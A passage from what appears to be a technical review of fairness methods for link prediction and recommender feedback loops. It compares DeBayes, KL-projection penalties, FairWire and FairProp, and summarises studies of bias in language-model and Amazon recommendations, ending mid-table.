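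while the adversary minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the link predictor gains from confusing the adversary. FLIP, one of the methods that Marey and colleagues tried on generated graphs, works this way.

If adversarial training succeeded completely, the representations would have the same distribution in every group, which is also the goal of DyadicOT. This is hard to achieve for articles, because the words that reveal an article's category also help predict what it cites. Kariotakis and Konar note that training two networks with opposing objectives can be unstable.

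### DeBayes and its prior

DeBayes (Buyl and De Bie, 2020) gives the model the group pattern in advance so that the representations don't have to encode it. It builds on conditional network embedding (CNE), which places linked nodes close together in space. CNE starts from a prior probability for each link, based on how many links each node has. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a link are the prior odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the nodes.

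DeBayes trains an embedding with a prior that includes how often each pair of groups is linked, then predicts links with a prior that leaves the groups out. Suppose the training prior gives odds of 0.2 to a within-group pair and 0.01 to a cross-group pair, and both pairs are close enough in the embedding to multiply their odds by 10. Their odds in training are then 2 and 0.1. If the prediction prior gives both pairs odds of 0.05, their predicted odds are both 0.5. The method works only if the embedding distances don't encode the group pattern.

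### The distance to the nearest fair model

Buyl and De Bie (2021), in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*, propose a penalty that can be added to many kinds of link predictor. For parity, they call a model fair if the average predicted probability is the same for every pair type, which is stricter than a parity gap of zero. Among all fair models, they find the one closest to the current model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, called its I-projection, and use the remaining divergence as the penalty. If $h$ is the model, $h_F$ its projection and $\hat p$ the observed graph, training minimises

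$$D_{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,h)+\gamma\,D_{KL}(h_F\,\|\,h).$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The projection multiplies the odds of every pair of a given type by one factor, chosen so that all types have the same average score. In the six-article graph, the average scores are 0.57 within category A, 0.63 within category B and 0.39 across categories, and the average over all 15 pairs is 0.48. To bring each type's average to 0.48, the projection multiplies the odds by 0.67, 0.53 and 1.42 respectively. The KL divergence, summed over all pairs, is 0.34.

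The projected scores would be poor predictions here. The score for the unlinked pair 1–4 rises from 0.44 to 0.53, while the score for the true link 5–6 falls from 0.67 to 0.51, and the AUC drops from 0.81 to 0.33. The example exaggerates the loss in predictive performance because the graph is tiny and most of the evidence for its links comes from the categories. Still, one might prefer a penalty to using the projection directly, since a penalty lets the model stop short of full parity.

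For equal opportunity, the same calculation covers only true links.

Buyl and De Bie tested the penalty on political blogs, film ratings and Facebook friendships, with ten random splits each. They measured the largest difference between the average scores of any two pair types. They also gave the sampled non-links extra weight to match their share of the whole network, so the result does not depend on how the test pairs were sampled. That dependence makes many published gaps hard to interpret.

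The table shows the results for the blogs, where party is the sensitive attribute. CFC (compositional fairness constraints) is an adversarial method by Bose and Hamilton, and the graph autoencoder is a GCN without node features. The rank score is the highest AUC obtained when using link scores to separate one pair type from the rest, so 0.5 is ideal. The last column is the AUC of a simple classifier that predicts a blog's party from its representation.

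| Method | AUC (%) | Largest parity gap (points) | Rank score | Party recovered (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC, adversary off | 93.8 | 14.5 | 0.66 | 97.7 |
| CFC, $\lambda=100$ | 78.9 | 5.8 | 0.63 | 85.9 |
| CFC, $\lambda=1000$ | 54.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 59.5 |
| CNE | 96.2 | 7.7 | 0.68 | 97.9 |
| DeBayes | 93.7 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 69.9 |
| CNE, KL penalty for parity | 88.2 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 76.5 |
| Graph autoencoder | 89.1 | 11.8 | 0.75 | 98.3 |
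| Graph autoencoder, KL penalty for parity | 77.5 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 82.5 |

The adversary closed the gap only when the model had almost stopped predicting links. With the KL penalty, the autoencoder's gap nearly vanished, although a classifier could still recover the party fairly well from its representations. Equal average scores therefore don't require representations free of group information, and a method that removes this information may reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

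The rank score is needed because a model can shrink its parity gap by moving all its scores closer together without changing their order. In Buyl and De Bie's example, one model gives favoured pairs 0.9 and others 0.5, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.5. The gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but the favoured pairs still rank above all the others. On the blogs, the autoencoder's rank score fell from 0.75 to 0.58, so the penalty did change the order.

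DeBayes reduced the gap on the blogs from 7.7 to 1.2 points compared with CNE. Buyl and De Bie write that DeBayes did not improve fairness over CNE, but this is true only of the other two networks. On the blogs, the KL penalty reduced the gap by about as much with the same base model, but its AUC was more than five points lower than that of DeBayes. The blog result is also consistent with how well DeBayes worked on the generated graphs that Marey and colleagues modelled on political blogs.

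The KL penalty for parity helped little where the gap was already small, and on the film ratings it increased the gap in two of four models. The penalty for equal opportunity lowered the AUC less and usually reduced the gap. On the blogs, it reduced the autoencoder's gap among true links from 34.6 to 1.4 points, while the AUC fell from 89.1% to 86.5%. Training takes longer with either penalty. A simple inner-product model took 60 seconds to train on the blogs without a penalty and 349 seconds with the parity penalty, although Buyl and De Bie show that a sample of the pairs is enough to estimate the projection well.

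### The FairWire penalty

Kose and Shen derive their penalty from the optimal ratio of within-group to cross-group links. A group with $n_k$ of the $N$ nodes has this ratio when

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{n_k}-\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{N-n_k}=0.$$

The penalty is the absolute value of the left side, added up over the groups. It uses the probabilities $\hat y_{ij}$ that the model predicts, not the links in the graph. Calculating it for all pairs would be slow in a large network, so each training step covers only a batch $\mathcal B$ of nodes:

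$$\mathcal L_{\text{FW}}=\sum_k\left|\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in\mathcal B\\ s_i=s_j=k}}\hat y_{ij}-\frac{1}{N-n_k}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in\mathcal B\\ s_i=k,\;s_j\neq k}}\hat y_{ij}\right|.$$

Training minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus $\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{FW}}$.

Take a network of 100 articles, 40 in category A and 60 in category B, and a batch with two articles from A and three from B. Suppose the model gives every within-category pair 0.6 and every cross-category pair 0.2. As the formula is written, it counts each pair in both orders and each article's pairing with itself. The sums are then:

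| Category | Within-category sum | Cross-category sum | Term in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 2.4/40 − 1.2/60 = 0.04 |
| B | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 5.4/60 − 1.2/40 = 0.06 |

The penalty is 0.10. If every pair had a score of 0.3, both terms would be zero.

However, this works neatly only because the batch has the same mix of categories as the network. If a batch had three articles from A and two from B, a model that scores every pair 0.3 would have a penalty of 0.06, although it treats all pairs alike. Larger batches usually come closer to the network's mix, so this noise matters less.

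Over the whole network, each term equals $n_k$ times the difference between two average scores, one for pairs within group $k$ and one for pairs between group $k$ and all other nodes. The penalty is therefore close to penalising each group's parity gap directly. Its usefulness doesn't depend on Kose and Shen's bound, which is too loose to justify it. But like the optimal ratio, it can miss a model that favours some pairs of categories over others, which the KL penalty would detect.

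### Results on the four networks

Kose and Shen compared their penalty with adversarial training, FairDrop and FairAdj. The gaps are in percentage points, with standard deviations over five random splits.

| Method | Cora: AUC (%) | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Citeseer: AUC (%) | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GCN | 94.4 | 27.0 ± 1.4 | 9.1 ± 1.4 | 96.2 | 27.4 ± 1.2 | 7.4 ± 1.3 |
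| Adversarial | 87.8 | 24.3 ± 6.4 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 93.5 | 14.0 ± 10.4 | 6.5 ± 4.7 |
| FairDrop | 94.1 | 7.9 ± 4.3 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 95.9 | 13.8 ± 6.2 | 5.6 ± 1.9 |
| FairAdj | 82.0 | 14.8 ± 0.9 | 7.4 ± 1.2 | 84.8 | 16.0 ± 11.9 | 5.9 ± 3.4 |
| FairWire penalty | 92.2 | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 96.0 | 8.6 ± 0.8 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |

FairAdj ran out of memory on the co-purchase networks. Kose and Shen report results there for their own penalty with its strength, $\lambda$, set to 0.01 and 0.05 on Amazon Photo and to 0.1 and 0.5 on Amazon Computers.

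| Method | Photo: AUC (%) | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Computers: AUC (%) | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GCN | 97.0 | 32.7 ± 1.0 | 8.0 ± 0.5 | 96.1 | 23.7 ± 0.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 29.6 ± 0.9 | 8.0 ± 1.1 | 95.6 | 22.7 ± 1.1 | 4.7 ± 1.0 |
| FairDrop | 95.4 | 28.6 ± 1.4 | 8.5 ± 1.5 | 95.6 | 21.3 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 0.8 |
| FairWire penalty, weaker | 97.3 | 27.8 ± 0.5 | 7.1 ± 0.4 | 96.1 | 20.4 ± 0.4 | 4.2 ± 0.5 |
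| FairWire penalty, stronger | 94.9 | 24.6 ± 1.0 | 6.2 ± 1.2 | 93.9 | 15.4 ± 1.0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

The FairWire penalty gives the smallest average parity gap on every network. At the stronger setting, it removed 82% of the gap on Cora, 69% on Citeseer, 35% on Amazon Computers and 25% on Amazon Photo. The loss of AUC was negligible on Citeseer. It was between 2.2 and 2.3 points on the other three networks, where the gap fell by 22 points on Cora but only about 8 points on each Amazon network.

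FairWire's lead over the other methods is less certain on the citation networks. On Cora, FairDrop's gap was three points larger than FairWire's, but its AUC was two points higher, so a reader who cares about accuracy could reasonably prefer FairDrop. On Citeseer, the adversarial model's gap varied so much that its average is uncertain by about 4.6 points, nearly as much as the difference between that average and FairWire's.

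Kose and Shen also tuned the methods unevenly. They tried four values of $\lambda$ for their own penalty, three for the adversary and two settings for FairDrop. For FairAdj, they used the values Li and colleagues suggested, without further tuning.

A low parity gap alongside a high AUC may also mean only that the scores have moved closer together. In a test with equal numbers of links and non-links from Cora, a model that gave every link 0.54 and every non-link 0.46 would rank them perfectly and have a parity gap of about 5 points. Such compression would shrink both gaps in the same proportion. They did shrink similarly on Cora (by 82% and 77%) and Amazon Photo (25% and 22%), but not on the other two networks. A measure of order, such as Buyl and De Bie's rank score, would help show whether compression explains the smaller gaps, but Kose and Shen report none.

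### Why the co-purchase networks resist

Kose and Shen don't explain the weaker results on the Amazon networks. One possible reason is that the penalty is smaller relative to the prediction loss in larger networks. In a batch of $b$ nodes with the network's mix of categories, a difference of $\Delta$ between within-category and cross-category scores adds $b^2\Delta/N$ to the penalty, while the prediction loss, as they write it, is a sum over about $b^2$ pairs. The same $\lambda$ therefore gives the penalty about a fifth as much weight on Amazon Computers as on Cora, which has a fifth as many nodes.

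Their tests of different $\lambda$ values fit this pattern. The share of the parity gap removed falls steadily with the size of the network:

| Network | Nodes | Gap removed at $\lambda=0.01$ | Gap removed at $\lambda=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 40% | 82% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 37% | 55% |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 15% | 25% |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 1% | 4% |

These figures may be unreliable because the same appendix contains errors. For Amazon Computers at $\lambda=0.1$, it gives a parity gap of 14.5 points, while the main results give 20.4. For Amazon Photo at the same setting, it gives identical figures for link prediction and graph generation, even though these are different experiments.

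Size can't be the whole explanation. By the calculation above, $\lambda=0.5$ on Amazon Computers is about as strong as $\lambda=0.1$ on Cora. At those settings, the penalty removed 35% of the gap on Amazon Computers and 83% on Cora, with a similar drop in AUC. FairDrop and adversarial training, which don't use this formula, also achieved little on the Amazon networks.

The density of the networks may matter more, though this is conjecture. At the setting Kose and Shen used, FairDrop keeps 34% of within-category links and 66% of cross-category links. This leaves an average article in Cora with about one link within its category and half a link outside it, so its neighbourhood contains little evidence of its category. An average product in Amazon Photo still has about nine links within its category and three or four outside it, which provide plenty of evidence. A penalty would face the same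 difficulty on Amazon Photo, because it would have to suppress the very clear signal of category that a model gets from averaging over some 30 neighbours.

The features could also contribute. The Amazon networks have far fewer word features than Cora or Citeseer, so a model that can't rely on category may have less evidence left for ranking products. Neither explanation has been tested, but thinning the Amazon networks to four links per product, or removing half of Cora's vocabulary, would be a simple way to separate them.

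### Fair copies of a network

Since unmodified copies had widened the parity gap, Kose and Shen also built the penalty into a diffusion model and called the full method FairWire. It adds noise in three stages. At each stage, every pair of nodes either keeps its status (linked or unlinked) or gets a new one at random, with links as common as in the real network. The neural network that removes the noise also receives each node's true category, and its training loss includes $\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{FW}}$ so that the recovered links are less biased towards pairs in the same category. To make a copy, FairWire first draws new category labels in their original proportions.

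The copies come with artificial labels, so other researchers could apply further fairness methods to them without seeing anyone's real attributes. Kose and Shen tested ten copies of each network in the same way as the unmodified networks.

| Network | Method | AUC (%) | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Unmodified copies | 87.3 ± 1.1 | 35.7 ± 1.7 | 13.3 ± 0.8 |
| | Copies treated with FairAdj | 82.1 ± 1.1 | 15.5 ± 2.4 | 6.3 ± 2.1 |
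| | Adversarial generator | 83.7 ± 5.6 | 16.4 ± 9.8 | 7.8 ± 5.8 |
| | FairWire | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 12.9 ± 6.4 | 4.3 ± 3.6 |
| Citeseer | Unmodified copies | 92.2 ± 1.1 | 37.6 ± 1.3 | 13.5 ± 0.9 |
| | Copies treated with FairAdj | 82.7 ± 2.8 | 15.5 ± 2.7 | 8.0 ± 1.5 |
| | Adversarial generator | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 24.2 ± 5.8 | 10.3 ± 1.7 |
| | FairWire, $\lambda=0.1$ | 91.3 ± 2.8 | 18.4 ± 6.9 | 7.8 ± 2.8 |
| | FairWire, $\lambda=1$ | 83.5 ± 7.8 | 7.0 ± 6.3 | 3.1 ± 3.0 |
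| Amazon Photo | Unmodified copies | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 33.5 ± 0.3 | 10.0 ± 0.6 |
| | Adversarial generator | 94.2 ± 1.2 | 29.2 ± 2.8 | 7.1 ± 2.6 |
| | FairWire | 93.9 ± 0.4 | 25.3 ± 0.8 | 3.1 ± 0.3 |

FairWire more than reversed the increase in gaps caused by graph generation. On all three networks, predictors trained on its generated copies had smaller gaps than those trained on the real graph, and the gaps stayed small when the predictors were tested on real links. Amazon Photo again had the smallest improvement in parity, though its equal-opportunity gap fell by more than two-thirds.

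The variation between copies is a practical weakness. An organisation would probably publish one copy, and on Cora a typical copy could lead to a parity gap of 7 points or 19, so the organisation would have to test several before choosing. At the stronger setting on Citeseer, the accuracy of the resulting predictors also varies widely.

*FAROS* provides a partial replication. New runs of FairWire gave parity gaps of 10.0 points on Cora, 19.6 on Citeseer and 24.4 on Amazon Photo, all close to the original figures, although the AUC on Cora was three points lower. The adversarial and FairAdj results match Kose and Shen's to the last digit, so they were evidently copied and add no evidence about the ranking. The new runs also produced one discrepancy on Amazon Photo, where unmodified copies gave a slightly smaller parity gap than the real network (30.9 points instead of 32.6).

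### Later comparisons

In 2026, Kariotakis and Konar reran the FairWire penalty, FairDrop and FairAdj to compare them with their own method, FairProp. Their untreated model, APPNP, transforms each node's features and then repeatedly averages the results over neighbourhoods. FairProp changes the averaging and leaves the training objective alone. After each round of averaging, it shifts every node's representation by the difference between the overall average and the average of the node's group, which makes all the group averages equal. Each cell gives the AUC in percent, followed by the parity gap in points, averaged over 20 runs.

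| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated APPNP | 90.8; 3.1 | 88.5; 1.4 | 95.7; 8.1 |
| FairDrop | 92.2; 2.2 | 90.0; 1.5 | 96.7; 6.0 |
| FairAdj | 91.5; 1.9 | 88.8; 1.3 | 96.9; 5.0 |
| FairWire penalty | 81.1; 0.0 | 81.7; 0.0 | 91.7; 0.1 |
| FairProp | 89.7; 0.3 | 87.5; 0.2 | 94.2; 0.3 |

The FairWire penalty again has a smaller gap than FairDrop and FairAdj, but its AUC on Cora is almost ten points below the untreated model's, compared with about two points in Kose and Shen's experiment. FairAdj lowered AUC on Cora by 12 points in their experiment but did not lower it here.

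The two experiments differ in more than the base model, since the untreated gap on Cora is 3.1 points in one and 27.0 in the other. A gap of 3.1 points leaves little to correct, and a penalty strong enough to bring it to zero may have been too strong. Kariotakis and Konar used published settings where they could find them. Each paper reports that its own method achieves the best balance, which may partly reflect how carefully its authors tuned it. Plotting accuracy against the gap for many values of $\lambda$ would be fairer than comparing single settings.

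Kariotakis and Konar also tried to remove FairProp's remaining gap of a few tenths of a point by penalising the spread of representations within each group. The gap reached zero, but by then the AUC had collapsed because all the representations were becoming nearly identical. The FairWire penalty may reach a gap of zero in a similar way.

Studies also disagree on how the older methods rank. Kose and Shen found a smaller parity gap for FairDrop than for FairAdj on both citation networks, while Spinelli and colleagues and Kariotakis and Konar found the reverse. Kose and Shen's result for FairDrop on Cora is especially hard to reconcile with that of Spinelli and colleagues. FairDrop reduced the gap by 19 points in Kose and Shen's study and by less than one in the earlier study, even though Kose and Shen used a weaker bias. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated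 Data Augmentations* (2024) reports a gap of 45.0 points for FairDrop with a graph attention network on Citeseer, more than three times Kose and Shen's 13.8 with a GCN.

All these comparisons use average scores or decisions, so they show little about which pairs reach the top of a ranked list. Oldenburg and colleagues measured exposure when they reproduced the re-ranking method MORAL, but the only method they included from this group was FairAdj, not the FairWire penalty.

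## Simulated feedback and evidence from recommenders in use

The experiments described so far evaluate each model once, on a fixed network. A recommender in use can change the network it learns from. The model scores unlinked pairs, the service shows users the highest-scoring ones, and the next version of the model trains on a network that includes the links users accepted. If the model favours within-group pairs, each round can add more within-group links to the training data.

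In a citation network, feedback comes through new articles, because authors can't normally add references after publication. When an author finds a paper through a recommender and cites it, the citation becomes training data. Almost all the evidence on how such feedback loops affect groups comes from simulated social networks.

### Choice homophily and induced homophily

A network can be homophilous because people prefer their own group or because they rarely come across anyone else. Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, call these choice homophily and induced homophily. Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, count the influence of algorithms as induced. They also define choice homophily more broadly, as any tendency that comes from individuals' own characteristics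 and not from the existing network. For example, an author who cites work in the same field because it is the most relevant shows choice homophily, while one who never sees relevant work elsewhere, because reference lists and recommenders lead back to the same field, shows induced homophily.

Triadic closure, in which nodes that share a neighbour form a link, can produce induced homophily without any algorithm. In the model of Asikainen and colleagues, a randomly chosen person considers a candidate, who is a friend of a friend with probability $c$ and otherwise a random member of the network. The person accepts a candidate from the same group with probability $s$ and one from the other group with probability $1-s$. If the person accepts, the new link replaces one of their existing links.

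If the two groups are equally large and a share $h$ of links is within-group, a friend of a friend belongs to one's own group with probability

$$h^2+(1-h)^2.$$

At $h=0.8$, a friend of a friend comes from the same group with probability 0.68, compared with 0.50 for a random stranger and 0.80 for an existing friend. Triadic closure alone therefore can't maintain the existing level of homophily, but it can amplify a preference for same-group links. With $s=0.7$, 70% of links end up within-group if all candidates are random, and 75% if half are friends of friends. With $s=0.8$, the share rises from 80% to 90% if 60% of candidates are found through friends.

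*On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) argues that triadic closure can make a network more integrated. It can also have the opposite effect, because meeting friends of friends mixes the groups more than keeping existing friends does but less than meeting strangers. Whether a friend-of-a-friend recommender increases homophily therefore depends partly on how its users would otherwise have found new contacts.

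Asikainen and colleagues also fitted their model to real networks. Among political blogs and in the largest of 100 university Facebook networks, the estimated preference was weaker than the observed homophily would suggest, by up to about 60% if every new link closes a triangle. The estimates also assume that the network has reached a stable state and that no other process affects it. In some versions of the model, a network can stay segregated after preferences weaken, so acting early would be easier than reversing segregation later.

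### Who gains visibility from people recommenders

In 2018, Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau studied whether recommendations create a glass ceiling, a barrier that becomes harder to pass at higher levels of popularity. The Morning Paper's blog post *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) summarises their model. New members join one at a time, and a minority share $r$ of them belong to the red group. Each new member either picks someone at random or copies one of a random member's links, which favours people who are already popular. Members always accept links within their own group but accept cross-group links only with a fixed probability. In a second version, some links come from a recommender that takes a two-step random walk.

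The red group's share of all link ends settles below $r$ without recommendations, and even lower with them. The recommender doesn't use group labels, so the additional loss comes from the network structure it uses.

The researchers also applied two recommendation methods to Instagram data from 2014, before the service introduced its own suggestions. Martineau (2018) reports in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* that 54% of the 550,000 users were women. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to do so for women's photos as for men's.

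Women made up 48% of users with at least ten connections. They would have made up 36% of the users recommended at least ten times by the Adamic–Adar method, which scores pairs by their shared neighbours, and 30% of those recommended that often by a random walk. Martineau's wording could also mean percentages of all women, but the 48% for women and the matching 52% for men add up to 100%, which suggests they are shares of one total. These results show what the two methods would have recommended, not what Instagram's users saw or accepted.

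Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, simulated the whole loop. Their earlier study, from 2020, had found that homophily affects a minority's visibility after a single round of recommendations. The new simulation began with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, divided by age. Fabbri and colleagues then reassigned some users and links to create networks with different minority sizes and levels of homophily. Each simulation repeated four steps 20 times:

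1. Train a recommender on the current network.
2. Choose 20% of users at random and show each of them three friends of friends.
3. Let each user accept one suggestion on average.
4. Add the accepted links and never suggest the rejected ones again.

Exposure here means the share of all suggestions that pointed to members of the minority. In the table, the share of links received at the start is calculated from the published settings, assuming that both groups create the same number of links per person.

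| Minority's share of users | Minority's links that stay in the group | Majority's links that stay in the group | Links the minority receives at the start | Minority's exposure relative to its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 14% | above |
| 45% | 95% | 55% | 68% | above |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 34% | above |
| 30% | 5% | 70% | 23% | below |

The direction of each result matches the starting network, so a minority that already receives more links than its size would suggest also gets more than its share of recommendations. This is compatible with the glass-ceiling model, which assumes that both groups are equally reluctant to accept cross-group links. In the three networks where the minority gained, it was more homophilous relative to chance than the majority. The Instagram result fits this pattern, since men were the smaller group but had the stronger preference for their own.

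The recommenders differed in how much they widened the gap. With a collaborative-filtering method, which infers preferences from patterns of existing links, a homophilous minority's exposure rose quickly and then levelled off. With SALSA, a random-walk method that Twitter used as a basis for its suggestions, exposure was still rising after 20 rounds. Adamic–Adar and a random choice among friends of friends changed the minority's exposure much less.

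A group's higher exposure may benefit only a few of its members. In the network with a 10% minority, the most-followed 1% of the minority received more than 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. Ferrara and colleagues cite related evidence from Tumblr and Flickr, where recommendations favoured users who were already well connected.

Fabbri and colleagues tried several rules for how users choose among suggestions and found that the choice of rule made little difference to the results. However, none of the rules let users prefer their own group, and every new link came from a recommendation. The simulations therefore show how a recommender can amplify an existing pattern, but not how its influence would combine with users' continuing preference for their own group.

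### A model that separates preference from feedback

Perez and colleagues model both influences with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes later events more likely. Here an event is an interaction between two people, and each pair type $p$ has its own rate:

$$\lambda_p(t)=\mu_p+\sum_q\sum_{t_k<t}\alpha_{pq}\,e^{-\beta(t-t_k)}.$$

The inner sum covers the times $t_k$ of past events of type $q$. The constant $\mu_p$ is the baseline rate and represents choice homophily. Each event of type $q$ raises the rate for type $p$ by $\alpha_{pq}$, and this increase, which represents induced homophily, decays at rate $\beta$. On average, one event of type $q$ directly causes $\alpha_{pq}/\beta$ further events of type $p$.

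The model provides two measures of homophily. Cumulative bias is the share of all past interactions that were within-group. Instantaneous bias is the within-group share of the current rates,

$$B_{\text{inst}}(t)=\frac{\lambda_{\text{within}}(t)}{\lambda_{\text{within}}(t)+\lambda_{\text{cross}}(t)}.$$

Suppose 900 of a network's first 1,000 links are within-group. A new recommender then takes over, and 60 of the next 100 links are within-group. Cumulative bias is $960/1100$, or 87%, while instantaneous bias, estimated from the new links, is 60%. At the new rate, cumulative bias would fall to 70% only after another 1,900 links. A harmful change would also be slow to appear in the cumulative figure.

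**When the rates settle.** The rates settle if each interaction causes, in total, fewer than one further interaction on average. More precisely, let $A$ be the matrix of all the $\alpha_{pq}$, and let $\rho$ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A/\beta$. If $\rho<1$, the average rates approach

$$\lambda^*=(I-A/\beta)^{-1}\mu.$$

If each pair type influences only itself, this simplifies to $\mu_p/(1-\alpha_p/\beta)$. For example, suppose choice alone would produce three within-group and two cross-group interactions a day, so 60% are within-group. If each within-group interaction causes 0.5 more and each cross-group interaction causes 0.2 more, the rates settle at $3/0.5=6$ and $2/0.8=2.5$. Instantaneous bias is then 71%, of which 11 points are induced. If each interaction of either type caused 0.5 more, total activity would double but the within-group share would stay at 60%.

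Strong feedback therefore need not increase homophily much. In Perez and colleagues' example of a professional network, 87% of interactions are within-gender at the listed baseline rates. Solving the equation with their listed feedback strengths gives more than double the total activity, but the within-gender share is still 87%.

The rates also provably approach their stable values exponentially, at a speed just below $\beta(1-\rho)$. Convergence takes about five times as long at $\rho=0.9$ as at $\rho=0.5$. An intervention that promotes cross-group links can increase $\rho$ because it adds feedback of its own, so its early results may be a poor guide to its long-term effect. Stability doesn't imply equality, since a network can settle at a very high level of homophily.

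Perez and colleagues tested six link predictors, both ordinary and fairness-aware, on simulated networks of 300 people in three groups. In the first phase, links depended on group, popularity and personal traits unrelated to group. In the second, a trained predictor gave active users three suggestions at a time, and either stayed fixed or was retrained halfway through. The table gives averages over ten runs, with parity gaps in percentage points.

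| Predictor | Instantaneous bias, fixed → retrained | Parity gap, fixed → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.75 → 0.80 | 37 → 43 |
| CrossWalk | 0.73 → 0.81 | 35 → 43 |
| UGE | 0.68 → 0.71 | 24 → 31 |
| Node2vec | 0.63 → 0.65 | 20 → 20 |
| DeBayes | 0.64 → 0.63 | 18 → 18 |
| FairDrop | 0.63 → 0.61 | 17 → 17 |

Retraining made the GCN's recommendations more homophilous, and Perez and colleagues conclude that periodic updates amplify homophily when a model has no fairness constraint. However, the effect of retraining did not consistently depend on whether a model was designed to be fair. Retraining increased bias for CrossWalk and UGE, although both aim to reduce it. Node2vec has no fairness constraint, but its results were close to those of DeBayes and FairDrop, which also aim to reduce bias.

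The labels for CrossWalk and UGE may also be swapped. The appendix reports strong within-group feedback for UGE, much like the GCN's, and weak and even feedback for CrossWalk, but the table shows the reverse. Either way, one fairness method amplified homophily about as much as the ordinary GCN did.

FairDrop did much better on the simulated networks than on citation networks, where Spinelli and colleagues found that it hardly changed a GCN's parity gap. These simulated networks are small and have no article text, so they provide little evidence that FairDrop would prevent feedback in a citation recommender. Perez and colleagues also warn that FairDrop's stronger cross-group feedback might eventually make cross-group interactions grow without limit.

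In the simulations, the baseline rates come from the period before the recommender starts, but real platforms seldom offer such a period. Perez and colleagues applied their model to 581,443 retweet links among 70,384 German Twitter accounts in 2021. They found a peak in instantaneous bias in July, two months before the federal election, but don't claim that the campaign caused it. Twitter was already recommending content at the time, so the baseline can't represent users' choices alone.

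The researchers also defined the political groups partly from the retweets, using an algorithm to divide the accounts into communities whose members retweeted each other heavily and then labelling each community left or right. A high share of within-group retweets therefore partly reflects how they defined the groups. This affects the general level of bias more than its changes over time.

### Language models that suggest references

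Researchers increasingly use language models to find and select references. Several studies have tested these models for bias between groups of authors or levels of prestige, but not between article categories.

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) gave four models the title and abstract of an article, along with a list of 20 to 48 papers it cited, and asked them to select the ten most relevant. The study replaced the cited authors' names with clearly male or female ones and varied which papers got which gender, so that differences in content could not explain the results. It covered 660 articles from 22 fields.

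GPT-4o selected papers with male names from mostly female lists about 9% more often than papers with female names from equally skewed, mostly male lists. Claude Sonnet instead favoured whichever gender was in the majority, by about 4%. No model showed a significant gender gap when the list was evenly balanced. Instructing the models to ignore gender helped only modestly.

In a feedback loop, a model that prefers the majority would select more than a proportional share of papers from the group that already dominates the candidate list, which could make later lists more unequal. However, the experiment covered only one round and changed only names, so it doesn't show that a model would also favour the most common topic in a list. The results by field are grouped by the field of the article that needs references, not by the categories of the papers the model selects.

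*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by asking each to recommend one of ten papers for a research question. Swapping details such as venue, citation counts and authors' standing between high-prestige and low-prestige papers changed the recommendation in 39% of cases, and giving mid-ranking papers elite details changed it in 22%. Some changes may reflect ordinary variation between answers, because the models ran at their default settings, but the changes tended to favour papers with more prestigious details.

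Prestige could indirectly disadvantage a category whose venues have lower status or whose articles are cited less. Jinadu and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they compared papers within each of 25 computer science topics and scored prestige relative to the topic.

The closest evidence on categories comes from Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*. They asked three models to list 50 important papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence and compared the results with lists based on citation counts and expert judgement. One of their measures was interdisciplinarity, which is high if a paper's references cover many different fields fairly evenly. The recommended papers were mostly about as interdisciplinary as the papers in those lists, and significantly less so in only two cases.

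This is weak evidence that the models treat fields equally. At most 20% of any model's suggestions matched the reference lists. The researchers also left out interdisciplinary subjects, such as AI in healthcare, because most of the papers the models suggested for them didn't exist. A bias against cross-field work would be most likely to appear in those subjects. Tian and colleagues, unlike He, found no sign that the models favoured men when recommending scholars. Their task was very different, since the models had to recall famous names instead of choosing from a list.

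*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that published papers written with the help of language models cite more references, from a broader range of topics, than recent papers written without them. The models may have helped authors find work in neighbouring fields, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations, because authors who use language models may differ in subject or habits from those who don't. Some of the additional references may also be only loosely relevant.

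### Product recommendations on Amazon

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, studied a recommender in use by collecting recommendations from the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. They treated each recommendation as a link from one product to another and compared Amazon's own brands with those of other companies. The table shows how many product pages recommended an item on average.

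| Products | Brand | Ordinary recommendations | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Amazon | 46 | 520 |
| Batteries | other companies | 11 | 9 |
| Backpacks | Amazon | 45 | 164 |
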